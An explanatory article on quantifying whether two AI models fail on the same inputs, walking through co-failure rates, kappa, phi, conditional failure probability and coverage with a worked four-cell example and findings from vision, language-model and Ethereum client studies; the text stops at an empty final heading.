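# Quantifying Failure Independence Between Stochastic AI Models

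## What failing independently means

Two AI models fail independently when learning that one got an input wrong gives no information about whether the other did too. The idea comes from reliability engineering, where designers add spare components so that one can take over when another breaks. People now use AI models similarly, keeping a second model as a backup or having it check the first one's answers. The practical question is how likely the second model is to fail on an input that the first got wrong.

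Language models already routinely grade other models' test answers, filter training data and monitor deployed systems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) describe the weakness of such checks in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*: a second model exposes an error only by disagreeing, and agreement looks the same whether both models are right or both are wrong. If B fails wherever A fails, it catches none of A's errors, however accurate it is on everything else.

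### Counting joint failures

An *item* is one test input, such as a question, image, claim or programming task, given to every model being compared. A *failure* is an output that is wrong under the stated grading rule, so the same outputs can yield different failures under a strict rule and a lenient one. Model A's *failure rate*, p_A, is the share of items on which A fails, and p_B is the same share for B. The *co-failure rate*, p_AB, is the share of items on which both fail, whether or not they give the same wrong answer.

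Statistical independence is then an equation:

p_AB = p_A × p_B

Models A and B fail independently when B fails at the same rate on the items A fails on as it does on all items. In an invented example with 1,000 items, A fails on 100, B fails on 80, and both fail on 40.

| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fails** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **A succeeds** | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

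B fails on 8% of items, so if its failures were independent of A's, it would also fail on about 8 of the 100 items A gets wrong. The table has 40 joint failures. Chance would move the count a few above or below 8, but nowhere near 40. Someone relying on B as a backup would expect it to be right on about 92 of those 100 items, but it is right on only 60.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, derive the expected count slightly differently. They hold each program's number of failures fixed and imagine those failures scattered at random over the tests. The average overlap is then the product of the two failure counts divided by the number of tests, here 100 × 80 / 1,000 = 8. Because the expected overlap depends on how often each model fails, a raw count of joint failures means little by itself. Two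 poor models that each fail on half of 1,000 items would share about 250 failures by chance alone, so 40 would be remarkably low for them. The calculation also assumes that every item is equally likely to make a model fail, but real test items differ in difficulty.

The two failure rates do not determine how many failures A and B share. With totals of 100 and 80, they could share anywhere from 0 to 80, and independence would put the number at 8. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of systems that run two or more versions of a program side by side, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) prefer negative dependence to independence. Under negative dependence, one version does especially well on the inputs that give the other trouble, which in this example would mean fewer than 8 shared failures.

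Multiplying failure rates without counting joint failures assumes that the failures are independent. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that separate calls to a language model with different random seeds err independently, so two calls with error rate p both go wrong with probability p². They then calculate that a vote among five agents, each wrong 5% of the time, is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. They also consider relaxing the assumption, but their headline figure depends on it.

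Independence is a hard assumption to keep for copies of one model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 two-agent missions in which one agent handed its work to the next and fixed code scored the results. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Some of that overlap may come from the handoff, since the second agent works from what the first passes on. But the association between the failures fell significantly when the experimenters used a different model for the second agent, which suggests that sharing a model also contributed.

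### Four kinds of difference

Failure independence concerns whether two models have different failures. Differences in supplier, internal design, or output don't guarantee this, although it is tempting to accept them as evidence because they are easier to establish than a count of joint failures.

A model's supplier is the easiest thing to check, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will fail independently of another. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, using a different model helped, but also changing the vendor brought no significant further improvement, contrary to the prediction they had registered in advance. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 openly downloadable models from five families (developers' lines of related models). They had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors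 were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another way of reading the verdicts, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Much of the joint error comes from how often each model is wrong on its own, which pairing models from different families does not change.

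Internal design is harder to inspect but seems a better guide to independence, because two systems that work differently inside should fail differently. Littlewood and colleagues describe the hoped-for steps: people work in different ways, so they write different programs, which then fail on different inputs. Any of these steps may not hold. Nogueira and colleagues measured the last two separately, comparing how programs were written and then where they failed. Programs from different language models were less alike than programs from a single model, but they still failed on the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, similarly say of the models themselves that differences in architecture, size or training procedure do not ensure independent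 behaviour.

Different outputs are the thing most easily mistaken for different failures. Suppose someone asks two models for the capital of Australia. If one answers Sydney and the other Melbourne, the outputs differ but both models have failed. If one answers "Canberra" and the other gives a paragraph on how Canberra was chosen, neither has failed, even though the outputs differ much more. So a test of output diversity, whatever its result, gives little information about whether the backup will succeed when the first model fails.

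Tieman and Markou collected responses from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how far apart each pair of models was in meaning. They then looked at which pairs chose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated families of test questions. They also used their own measure, meant to capture how differently two models produce text, which is based on how much smaller a compression program can make two responses when it compresses them together. With that measure held fixed, distance in meaning predicted no reduction in shared wrong answers. Their own measure did predict a reduction, though modestly, with an average partial correlation of about −0.22. Other kinds of difference can therefore help in choosing which pairs to test, but with a correlation of that size, many pairs that look different still fail together.

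The word "independent" adds to the confusion, because in engineering it often means only that two teams wrote their programs without talking to each other. Littlewood and colleagues complain about the "profligate" use of the term and point out that only the statistical sense has a formal definition. Separate development may be a sensible way to pursue independent failures, but the four-cell table records what the programs did, not how the teams worked.

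### Fixed programs and stochastic models

Software engineers worked on this problem long before language models existed, and their equations also apply to these models. But a language model is less likely than an ordinary program to do the same thing again in the same circumstances, and less likely to have a specification that settles what it should have done.

The Ethereum blockchain is an example of both. It is a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync by following one protocol. Each computer runs a program called a client, and separate teams write the clients in different programming languages to a common specification. Having several clients is useful, according to the ethereum.org page *Client diversity*, because most of them are unlikely to share a given bug.

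An outage on 4 December 2025 supported that reasoning. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, nearly every computer running the Prysm client exhausted its resources while processing certain votes referring to an earlier block of the ledger. Over about four and a half hours, the network missed 18.5% of its scheduled blocks. Running many copies of Prysm gave no protection because every copy had the same fault, but other clients kept the network going. Prysm had clearly failed, because the specification requires clients to process those votes.

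In May 2023, Prysm and Teku, two clients written by separate teams, both failed on the same kind of input, votes that were valid but outdated. Lighthouse, a third client, dropped the votes and stayed up. At the worst point, participation in the network fell to about 31%, well under the two-thirds it needs to make transactions final.

Engineers then reproduced the failure and confirmed the fix, which would be hard to do with an AI model. *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality* (Thiery, 2023) describes how they rebuilt the conditions on a test network a few days later. They matched the number of voting participants, recreated the processing of deposits, and ran a client modified to send outdated votes. The failure came back, then went away the next day when they installed corrected versions of Prysm and Teku.

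Engineers call software faults systematic, meaning that a program that fails once on a particular input will fail there every time the exact circumstances recur, until somebody removes the fault. Those circumstances can be obscure. Prysm's faulty code of December 2025 had been on test networks for a month without anything triggering the fault.

Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program with a fixed fault can still have a *probability* of failure because its inputs arrive at random. Some inputs lead to failure and others do not, and nobody can say which will come next, so the sequence of failures is as uncertain as the sequence of inputs. A program's failure probability is the total probability of all the inputs it cannot handle. The formula p_AB = p_A × p_B therefore makes sense even for two programs with no randomness inside them.

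A language model adds its own randomness because it produces text by repeatedly sampling from possible continuations. It may therefore fail an item on one draw (one sampled output) and succeed on the same item on the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. Where they could, they set temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero. Models that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently. The remaining variation can come from rounding in the arithmetic or from how a busy server groups incoming requests.

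In principle, a model at temperature zero seems to be another fixed program, whose exact circumstances include the load on somebody else's server. Littlewood and colleagues mention similar failures in ordinary software, which depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing. But the person running the test cannot control the server's load, and the reasoning models in the study by Rabanser and colleagues had no temperature setting to turn down. Aviation regulators, by contrast, require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. An item in the "both fail" cell of the table stays there for two fixed programs under controlled conditions, but for two language models it may move to another cell on the next run.

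Results can also vary with wording. Rabanser and colleagues gave their models five rephrasings of each task, all with the same meaning, and found that some models were much more sensitive to the wording than others. A customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription", but a model may handle one request and fail on the other. This leaves some doubt about whether the test item is the request or one wording of it. If it is the request, a single wording is only a sample of it, and the recorded failure may be due to the phrasing.

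Counting failures also requires knowing the correct answer. Ethereum's engineers could look it up, but the answer key in a test set for AI models can be wrong. One of the two test sets that Rabanser and colleagues used simulates customer service. Cuadron and colleagues had already found errors, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26. Errors like these matter more for joint failures than for a single model's score, because when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are recorded as failing together. Much of what people ask of language models, such as advice or a summary of a long document, may have no answer key at all, so someone has to decide what counts as a failure before anyone can fill in the table.

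## Error consistency: agreement in correctness corrected for accuracy

Error consistency reduces the four-cell table to one number, kappa, which measures how far two models are right and wrong on the same items after correcting for their accuracy. Raw agreement, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, is misleading because accurate models agree most of the time just by being right.

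In the four-cell table, A and B are both right on 860 items and both wrong on 40, so they agree on 90% of items. Agreement is high largely because both models are usually right. A fails on 100 items and B on 80, so they would agree on 82% of items even if they never failed together, and on 98% if A failed on every item that B failed. Agreement therefore differs by only 16 percentage points between a very good backup and a very bad one. This range shrinks as models improve. Two models that are each right 99% of the time agree on at least 98% of items, even if they never fail together.

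### Subtracting the agreement due to accuracy

Kappa starts from the agreement that two independent models with the same accuracies would show. They would both be right on 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828 of items and both wrong on 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008, which makes an expected agreement of 0.836. Kappa is the excess over that figure, as a fraction of the largest excess there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

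For A and B, kappa is (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.064 / 0.164, or 0.39, so their agreement is 39% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative kappa means that they agree less often.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to compare the labels people give when they sort the same cases into categories. Error consistency applies the same formula to records of right and wrong, so the earlier wrong answers of Sydney and Melbourne count as agreement. The number of possible answers therefore doesn't matter, but kappa doesn't reflect which wrong answer each model gave.

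Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from independent models. A and B disagree on 10.0% of items, and independent models would disagree on 16.4%, so the ratio is 0.61 and kappa is 0.39. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models and people on questions about images, estimates the agreement expected by chance by simulating 100 responders with the model's exact accuracy and randomly placed errors.

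The other version connects kappa to the definition of independence. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, show that kappa is a rescaled covariance, a standard measure of how far two quantities vary together. For two models it becomes:

kappa = 2 × (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / (1 − expected agreement)

The term in brackets is the joint failure rate minus the rate expected under independence, here 0.040 − 0.008 = 0.032, or 32 items. The factor of 2 appears because, when each model's total number of failures is fixed, every extra shared failure also creates an extra shared success. Kappa is therefore above zero exactly when the co-failure rate is above the product of the two failure rates. Athreya and Malladi compare a model with a group of people, and in that comparison the covariance shows whether the model tends to fail on the items that people find hard. Kappa does not separate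 that shared difficulty from any closer connection between two models.

### Networks resemble each other more than they resemble people

Error consistency entered machine learning through vision research. By 2020, image-recognition networks and people were both so accurate on ordinary photographs that their scores no longer distinguished them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked whether networks and people made mistakes on the same images. They compared ten people with 16 convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, all trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

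The experimenters needed images that would cause errors, so they used 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The cue conflict images gave these average kappas:

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (a network from 2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 (a standard later network) and a person | 0.068 |
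| CORnet-S (a network modelled on the primate visual system) and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S has feedback connections that ResNet-50 lacks, and it led a benchmark of similarity to the primate brain, yet it made nearly the same errors as ResNet-50. In all three experiments, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The highest kappa on line drawings, 0.793, came from a pair of networks with 121 and 18 layers and different wiring. Geirhos and colleagues noted that combining networks therefore helps less than one would like.

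A year later, the larger study *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, and collected 85,120 human responses. On sketches, most of the models again made similar errors, even when they differed in both architecture and training objective. Training data seemed to matter more. Copies of one network trained on very different images had less similar errors than two different networks trained on the same images. The researchers suspect that any sufficiently flexible network will find the shortcuts in its data set, which are incidental regularities that help predict the labels. If that is right, someone who wants a backup model that fails differently should look for different training data before a different architecture, at least among image classifiers.

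### How accuracy limits kappa

Subtracting expected agreement does not fully remove the effect of accuracy on kappa. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that two models with different accuracies must disagree on some items, which caps kappa. A fails on 20 more items than B, so they can agree on at most 98% of items, and kappa cannot exceed (0.980 − 0.836) / 0.164 = 0.88.

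Kappa also has a minimum, which is just below zero for accurate models. If A and B never failed together, their kappa would be only −0.10. A value of −1 requires two models that are each right on exactly half the items and never on the same ones. When both models are accurate, kappa therefore barely reflects negative dependence, which a designer of backups would most like to see.

The cap on kappa affects how to interpret the 2020 results. When answers that match the shape count as correct, the ten people were right on about 78% of cue conflict images and ResNet-50 on 18%. For a person of average accuracy, that difference alone keeps kappa below about 0.12, so the observed 0.068 was more than half of the possible maximum. On line drawings, the same calculation gives a cap of about 0.05. The networks had similar accuracies, so the kappas between them could be much higher. The near-zero kappas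 between networks and people are therefore weak evidence that their errors were unrelated, but the cap doesn't weaken the evidence from the high kappas between networks.

The same arithmetic may partly explain a 2021 result. On the five image sets where people were more accurate than the models, a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its kappa with people. As a model improves on these images, its accuracy gets closer to that of people, which raises the cap on kappa.

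Kappa is uninformative when either model's accuracy is 0 or 1. If both models are perfect, expected agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. If only A is perfect, the two models agree on exactly the items B gets right. Observed and expected agreement then both equal B's accuracy, so kappa is 0 however accurate B is. Klein and colleagues prove this, and the same holds for a model that is always wrong.

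Kappa can also be close to zero when one model is nearly perfect. Suppose A fails on 2 of 1,000 items and B fails on 80, including both of A's. B is useless as a backup for A because it fails wherever A does. Yet kappa is only about 0.05, because the 78 items that only B fails far outnumber the two that both fail. It would be wrong to interpret this low value as near-independence.

### People and machines at similar accuracy

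Later vision studies provide a fairer comparison because models have caught up with people on distorted images. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built images with six artificial distortions unlikely to occur in web training data, such as covering the picture with geometric shapes. The best of their 58 models equalled or beat the best human observers. The errors still differed, with kappas between models and people of 0 to 0.4 according to the main text and 0.15 to 0.45 according to a figure caption. Each person saw different images, so the study has no kappa between people for comparison.

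Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) came closer to a matched comparison in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. They blurred images before showing them to a large open version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with captions. Its average kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. They argue that blurring imitates what the eye passes on during a brief glimpse. Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average, so the match in accuracy may explain some of the increase in kappa. Even with equal accuracy, the model's kappa with people remained 0.06 below the kappa between people.

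The gap can be much wider than that even when accuracy is equal. Athreya and Malladi scored 45 models on 80 silhouettes from the earlier experiments, on which pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.489. Two of the models, EVA02-MIM and SmolVLM-2B, were within a percentage point of human accuracy, but their kappas with people were only 0.368 and 0.303. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 had kappas with people below 0.489.

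The other four reached it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa, 0.589, followed by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Athreya and Malladi call this parity with people because the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human figure. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were no closer to people, scoring 0.329 and 0.389.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that no model they tested agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. They used older networks and a wider range of distortions, so the two results are compatible. In *HumanVQA*, the best kappa for any of 20 models was about 0.4, while one person's agreement with the rest was 0.63 or 0.51, depending on how the question and image were presented. When people had only a brief look, these figures dropped to 0.37 and 0.39. A kappa of 0.4 can therefore be well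 below human agreement or about equal to it, depending on the test.

### Kappa as a rate of copying

Kappa has no natural unit, so a value such as 0.39 is hard to interpret, but Klein and colleagues give it a concrete meaning. Suppose that on each item, model B copies model A's result, right or wrong, with a fixed probability. Otherwise B succeeds or fails at random, independently of A but with the same accuracy. They prove that kappa then equals the probability of copying. Two equally accurate models with a kappa of 0.39 therefore behave as if one copied the other's result on 39% of items and succeeded or failed independently on the rest.

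When accuracies differ, a correction factor enters. With A as the model being copied, the relation is:

kappa = copy probability × 2 p_A (1 − p_A) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the four-cell table, if B copies A, the factor is 0.18 / 0.164, or 1.10, and the copy probability is 0.36. If A copies B, the factor is 0.90 and the probability is 0.43. The table is consistent with both. The factor equals 1 if the two accuracies are equal or if the copied model is right on half the items. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that experiments comparing several models with people use images that people get right about half the time.

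Kappa cannot be interpreted as a probability of copying when it is negative. A positive kappa does not mean that copying took place, because two models developed in isolation would produce the same table if the same items happened to be hard for both. The copy model is most useful for planning how many items an experiment will need, because it can generate artificial records with any chosen accuracies and kappa.

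### How precise a measured kappa is

Accurate models fail on few items, so a small number of items can change kappa substantially. If A and B shared 30 failures instead of 40 among the 1,000 items, with each model's total failures unchanged, kappa would fall from 0.39 to 0.27. Many published kappas nevertheless had no measure of uncertainty.

Klein and colleagues calculate an uncertainty interval for kappa by bootstrapping, a standard way of estimating how much a result depends on the particular sample. For a test of 1,000 items, the analyst draws 1,000 items at random from the test, allowing repeats and keeping each item's two results together, then recalculates kappa, which will differ a little from the original. After thousands of repetitions, the uncertainty interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. For the four-cell table, a standard large-sample formula gives a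 similar interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.49.

In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, intervals were still about 0.2 wide at 400 items, which is roughly the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. Intervals were even wider for models that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With few items, the bootstrap values for such models were also too low on average, because some samples contained no failures by one of the models and so gave a kappa of zero.

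Their significance test estimates how often independent models would produce a kappa at least as far from zero as the one observed. It simulates many pairs of independent records, with accuracies drawn from the range that is plausible given the data, and counts how many have a kappa that extreme. A significant result is evidence against independence, but it doesn't show that one pair of models has a higher kappa than another, as a ranking requires.

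When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 52 models of the 2021 study, every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data could not support the differences between adjacent models. The overall order was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the original ranking and those from the bootstrap samples. The reanalysis also upheld the study's main finding that people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them.

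They then examined Brain-Score, a public benchmark that measures how closely models resemble the brain and uses the same human data. Per-image records were not available, so they simulated them with the copy model. A version of CLIP stayed in first place, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second.

For future comparisons, they recommend at least 1,000 items per model and an accuracy of about 75%, or 90% at most. The accuracy target is a compromise with their advice about images that people get right half the time. Running two AI models on 1,000 items is easy compared with testing people, but strong models may need unusually hard items to bring accuracy down to 75%. The intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of items, not for a language model's variation from run to run.

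### Similar errors and similar strategies

Researchers often use kappa to judge whether two systems solve a task in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann caution that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for this conclusion. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort lists by different methods but always return the same result, so comparing their outputs could not tell them apart.

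They also argue that a kappa of zero rules out a shared strategy, but this claim is less secure. Kappa is also zero when one of the two observers makes no mistakes. Random slips can hide a shared strategy too. Wolff and colleagues point out that lapses of attention and slips of the hand cause most of people's remaining mistakes when they have longer to look at an image. Two people who see in exactly the same way would then fail on different images.

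The strategy matters mainly for predicting what will happen on new items, since the table already records how often a backup failed on the test items. Xu and colleagues sorted distorted images by how hard people found them and compared the models at each level of difficulty. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, a newer design. Under severe distortion the order reversed, and on some kinds of image the convolutional networks' kappa with people fell almost to zero. One explanation they suggest is that shape and texture usually indicate the same object while an image is fairly clear, so a network that relies on texture can make the same mistakes as a person who relies on shape. Under heavier distortion, the two cues would more often indicate different objects, so the network and the person would more often make different mistakes.

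## Conditional failure probability and the rate of joint failure

Someone choosing a backup model wants to know how often it will fail on the items that the first model gets wrong. Kappa does not give that figure, because it combines shared failures with shared successes. The *conditional failure probability* does. It is the share of A's failures on which B fails too:

P(B fails | A fails) = p_AB / p_A

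P(B fails | A fails) is the probability that B fails given that A fails. In the four-cell table, B fails on 40 of A's 100 failures, so this probability is 0.40. If the failures were independent, it would equal B's overall failure rate, 0.08.

The conditional failure probability changes if the models swap roles. A fails on 40 of B's 80 failures, so P(A fails | B fails) is 0.50. The backup is therefore wrong on 40% of the items it receives when A runs first, and on 50% when B runs first. This difference does not make A the better model to run first, because B fails less often and so needs a backup less often. Both orders end in a joint failure on 4% of items (0.10 × 0.40 or 0.08 × 0.50).

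### Comparing joint failure with independence

Dividing the co-failure rate by the rate expected under independence gives a ratio:

p_AB / (p_A × p_B) = 0.040 / 0.008 = 5

A and B fail together five times as often as they would if their failures were independent, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates the joint failure rate by a factor of five. The ratio is the same whichever model runs first.

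An upper bound on the ratio is enough to limit the joint failure rate, even if the exact ratio is unknown. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes such a bound for a car's separate sensing systems. The goal is at most one accident from sensing errors per billion hours, and testing for that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving. If two systems each failed once in 10,000 hours and the ratio were at most 10, both would fail together at most once in 10 million hours, and much shorter tests could check the individual rates. But the shorter tests are enough only if the bound is correct, and the ratio can reach the thousands when failures are rare.

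*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, uses a different ratio. It divides the probability that the second answer fails when the first fails by the probability that the second fails when the first succeeds. For the four-cell table, this ratio is 0.40 / 0.044, or about 9 instead of 5. The published values range from 3.0 for a Mistral model to 10.7 for a Gemini model. Each value is based on one model's answers to two versions of the same question, so it measures how consistently a model repeats its errors, not how independent two models are.

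The *error correlation*, phi, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to the two models' records, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The product of the two records is 1 only on items where both models fail, so its average is p_AB. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, or p_AB − p_A × p_B, which is the same excess that appears in kappa. A record of 0s and 1s with average p has variance p(1 − p). Phi is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

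phi = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

For A and B, phi is 0.032 / 0.0814, or 0.39. Kappa also rounds to 0.39. The two measures differ only in what they divide the excess by, and they are equal when the models have the same failure rate. Otherwise, phi is further from zero.

Rearranging the definition gives a formula for the co-failure rate:

p_AB = p_A × p_B + phi × √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

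In the table, the independent part is 0.008 and the correlated part is 0.032, so correlation accounts for four in five joint failures.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same covariance to show that positive correlation makes a chain fail less often than independence would predict, and a backup arrangement fail more often. A chain, in which one model hands its work to another, fails if either model fails. In the table, this happens on 14.0% of items, while independence would predict 17.2%. A backup arrangement fails only if both models fail, which happens on 4.0% of items against a predicted 0.8%.

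Some published error correlations are on a different scale from phi and are not comparable with it, including those that use the similarly named phi_K. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) defines error correlation as the correlation between two models' error records, but for classifiers it reports phi_K because phi_K can detect non-linear relationships. Phi cannot miss such a relationship between two records of 0s and 1s, since zero covariance already means that they are independent.

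### Limits set by the failure rates

The models cannot both fail on more items than the better one fails on, so p_AB is at most the smaller of the two failure rates. If the rates add up to more than 1, some failures must overlap, because there are too few items to keep them apart. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) ≤ p_AB ≤ min(p_A, p_B)

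For A and B, these limits match the earlier range of 0 to 80 shared failures. The lower limit rises above zero only for poor models. When Gorbett and colleagues asked models directly whether claims were true, many answered "yes" so often that, in just over half of the comparisons, the two models' error rates on false claims added up to more than 1, which meant they had to share some errors.

The upper limit also caps phi. If A failed on everything B failed on, phi would be 0.072 / 0.0814, or 0.88. The actual phi is 44% of that maximum, because the table has 32 excess joint failures out of a possible 72. Dividing kappa by its maximum also gives 44%.

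This correction helps when one model is nearly perfect. In the earlier example where B shared both of A's failures, kappa is about 0.05 and phi is 0.15, but both are as high as the failure rates allow. Phi divided by its maximum is therefore 1, which correctly indicates that B is useless as a backup for A.

*Coverage* is the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

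coverage = 1 − p_AB / min(p_A, p_B)

B is the better model in the four-cell table, and A is right on 40 of B's 80 failures, so coverage is 0.50. If the two models' failures were independent, coverage would be 0.90. Gorbett and colleagues use coverage for true-or-false verdicts, where a right answer and a wrong one always disagree. A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, so if A and B gave such verdicts, a reviewer would have to settle 100 disagreements to find 40 of B's errors. The other 60 would be A's errors.

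*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models three voting AI agents using a related quantity, the fraction of the strongest agent's failure probability that comes from a cause that makes all three fail at once. It treats the remaining failures as independent. When failures are rare, nearly all joint failures come from the shared cause, so for two models the fraction is close to 1 minus coverage. In the four-cell table, the fraction would be 0.47, and 1 minus coverage is 0.50.

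### Which measure to use when failures are rare

The measures diverge as models improve. Suppose two models have the same failure rate p, and each fails on a share c of the other's failures. The ratio to independence is then c / p, while kappa and phi are both (c − p) / (1 − p). With c fixed at 0.4, the results are:

| Each model's failure rate | Ratio | Kappa and phi | Joint failures per million items | Joint failures if independent |
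|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0.33 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 40 | 0.39 | 4,000 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 4,000 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.01 |

In every row, the backup succeeds on 60% of the items the first model fails, so it is equally good throughout. Kappa and phi barely change, but the ratio rises a thousandfold because the joint failure rate predicted under independence falls much faster than the actual rate. A high ratio therefore does not by itself mean that the backup is bad. A low ratio can come from weak models, since two models that each fail on half the items cannot have a ratio above 2, even if they fail on exactly the same items.

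Phi can mislead in the other direction, because a value that looks negligible may matter a great deal. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, simplify the formula for two systems with the same very small failure rate:

p_AB ≈ phi × p + p²

Correlation accounts for most of the joint failure rate unless phi is about as small as p. If each system fails once in 10,000 items and phi is 0.01, both fail about once in a million items. Independent systems would fail together once in 100 million items.

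The choice of measure depends on the question:

| Question | Measure | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| How often will both models fail? | Co-failure rate | 0.04 |
| How often will B fail when A has failed? | Conditional failure probability | 0.40 |
| How far wrong is multiplying the failure rates? | Ratio to independence | 5 |
| How strongly do the failures go together? | Phi, or kappa | 0.39 |
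| How much of the possible excess overlap occurs? | Phi relative to its maximum | 0.44 |
| How many of the better model's errors does the other expose? | Coverage | 0.50 |

Anyone who publishes phi should also publish both failure rates, because a reader can then work out all the other values.

### Why lower correlation may not reduce joint failure

People often seek independence by choosing a second model from a different family. In the comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, this lowered phi from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures are averages over five datasets, which included simple facts, popular misconceptions and film reviews. They come from mass-mean probes, which are simple classifiers based on the difference between a model's average internal activity for true claims and for false ones.

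With logistic probes, which use logistic regression instead, phi fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The selection of models explains some of this. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in pairs from different families, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues kept only the other three families, the difference in accuracy disappeared. Phi still fell, from 0.36 to 0.30 with mass-mean probes and from 0.42 to 0.38 with logistic ones. Joint acceptance again fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and stayed at 8.4% with logistic ones. Matching the models by size as well left only 72 comparisons, and the reduction in phi was no longer statistically significant.

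The benefit was so small because the formula multiplies phi by a small number. In those three families, the mass-mean probes accepted about 21% of false claims. For two probes with that failure rate, the multiplier is 0.21 × 0.79, or about 0.17, so lowering phi by 0.07 reduces joint failure by only about 1.1 percentage points. The measured contribution of correlation fell by that much, from 4.9% to 3.8%, while the independent part stayed at about 5%. Joint acceptance varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the actual pair is much more informative than checking its families.

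Better accuracy made more difference. Gorbett and colleagues also took verdicts from the models' text outputs, adjusted to call as many claims true as the probes did. Two models then jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for mass-mean probes. Phi was slightly lower for the text outputs (0.25 against 0.28), so the probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer overall. Even so, disagreement between two probes exposed only about two-fifths of the better one's errors.

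A more independent model can be a worse backup. Suppose a third model, C, fails on 30% of items and has a phi of 0.15 with A. The formula gives a co-failure rate of 0.030 + 0.15 × 0.137, or 5.1%. C therefore fails on 51% of A's failures, while B fails on 40%, although C's errors are much less correlated with A's than B's are. A fully independent model would fail on A's failures at its own ordinary rate, so B is as good a backup for A as an independent model that fails on 40% of all items.

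The same trade-off appears in an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues with small image classifiers. Training two networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, lowered phi from 0.73 to 0.66 but also lowered average accuracy from 72% to 66%. With those averages, the formula gives a joint failure rate of about 22% for networks trained on the same data and 26% for networks trained on different data. On handwritten letters, different training data lowered phi from 0.71 to 0.58, but the calculated joint failure rate stayed at about 6.5%. Different training data may make errors less alike, as the earlier vision studies suggested, without making the pair less likely to fail together.

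Littlewood and colleagues describe the same problem for methods of developing software. Pairing the best method with a very different one can be worse than using the best method twice, if the different method produces much less reliable programs. But two inferior methods can make the best pair if their programs fail on sufficiently different inputs.

### How many items a claim needs

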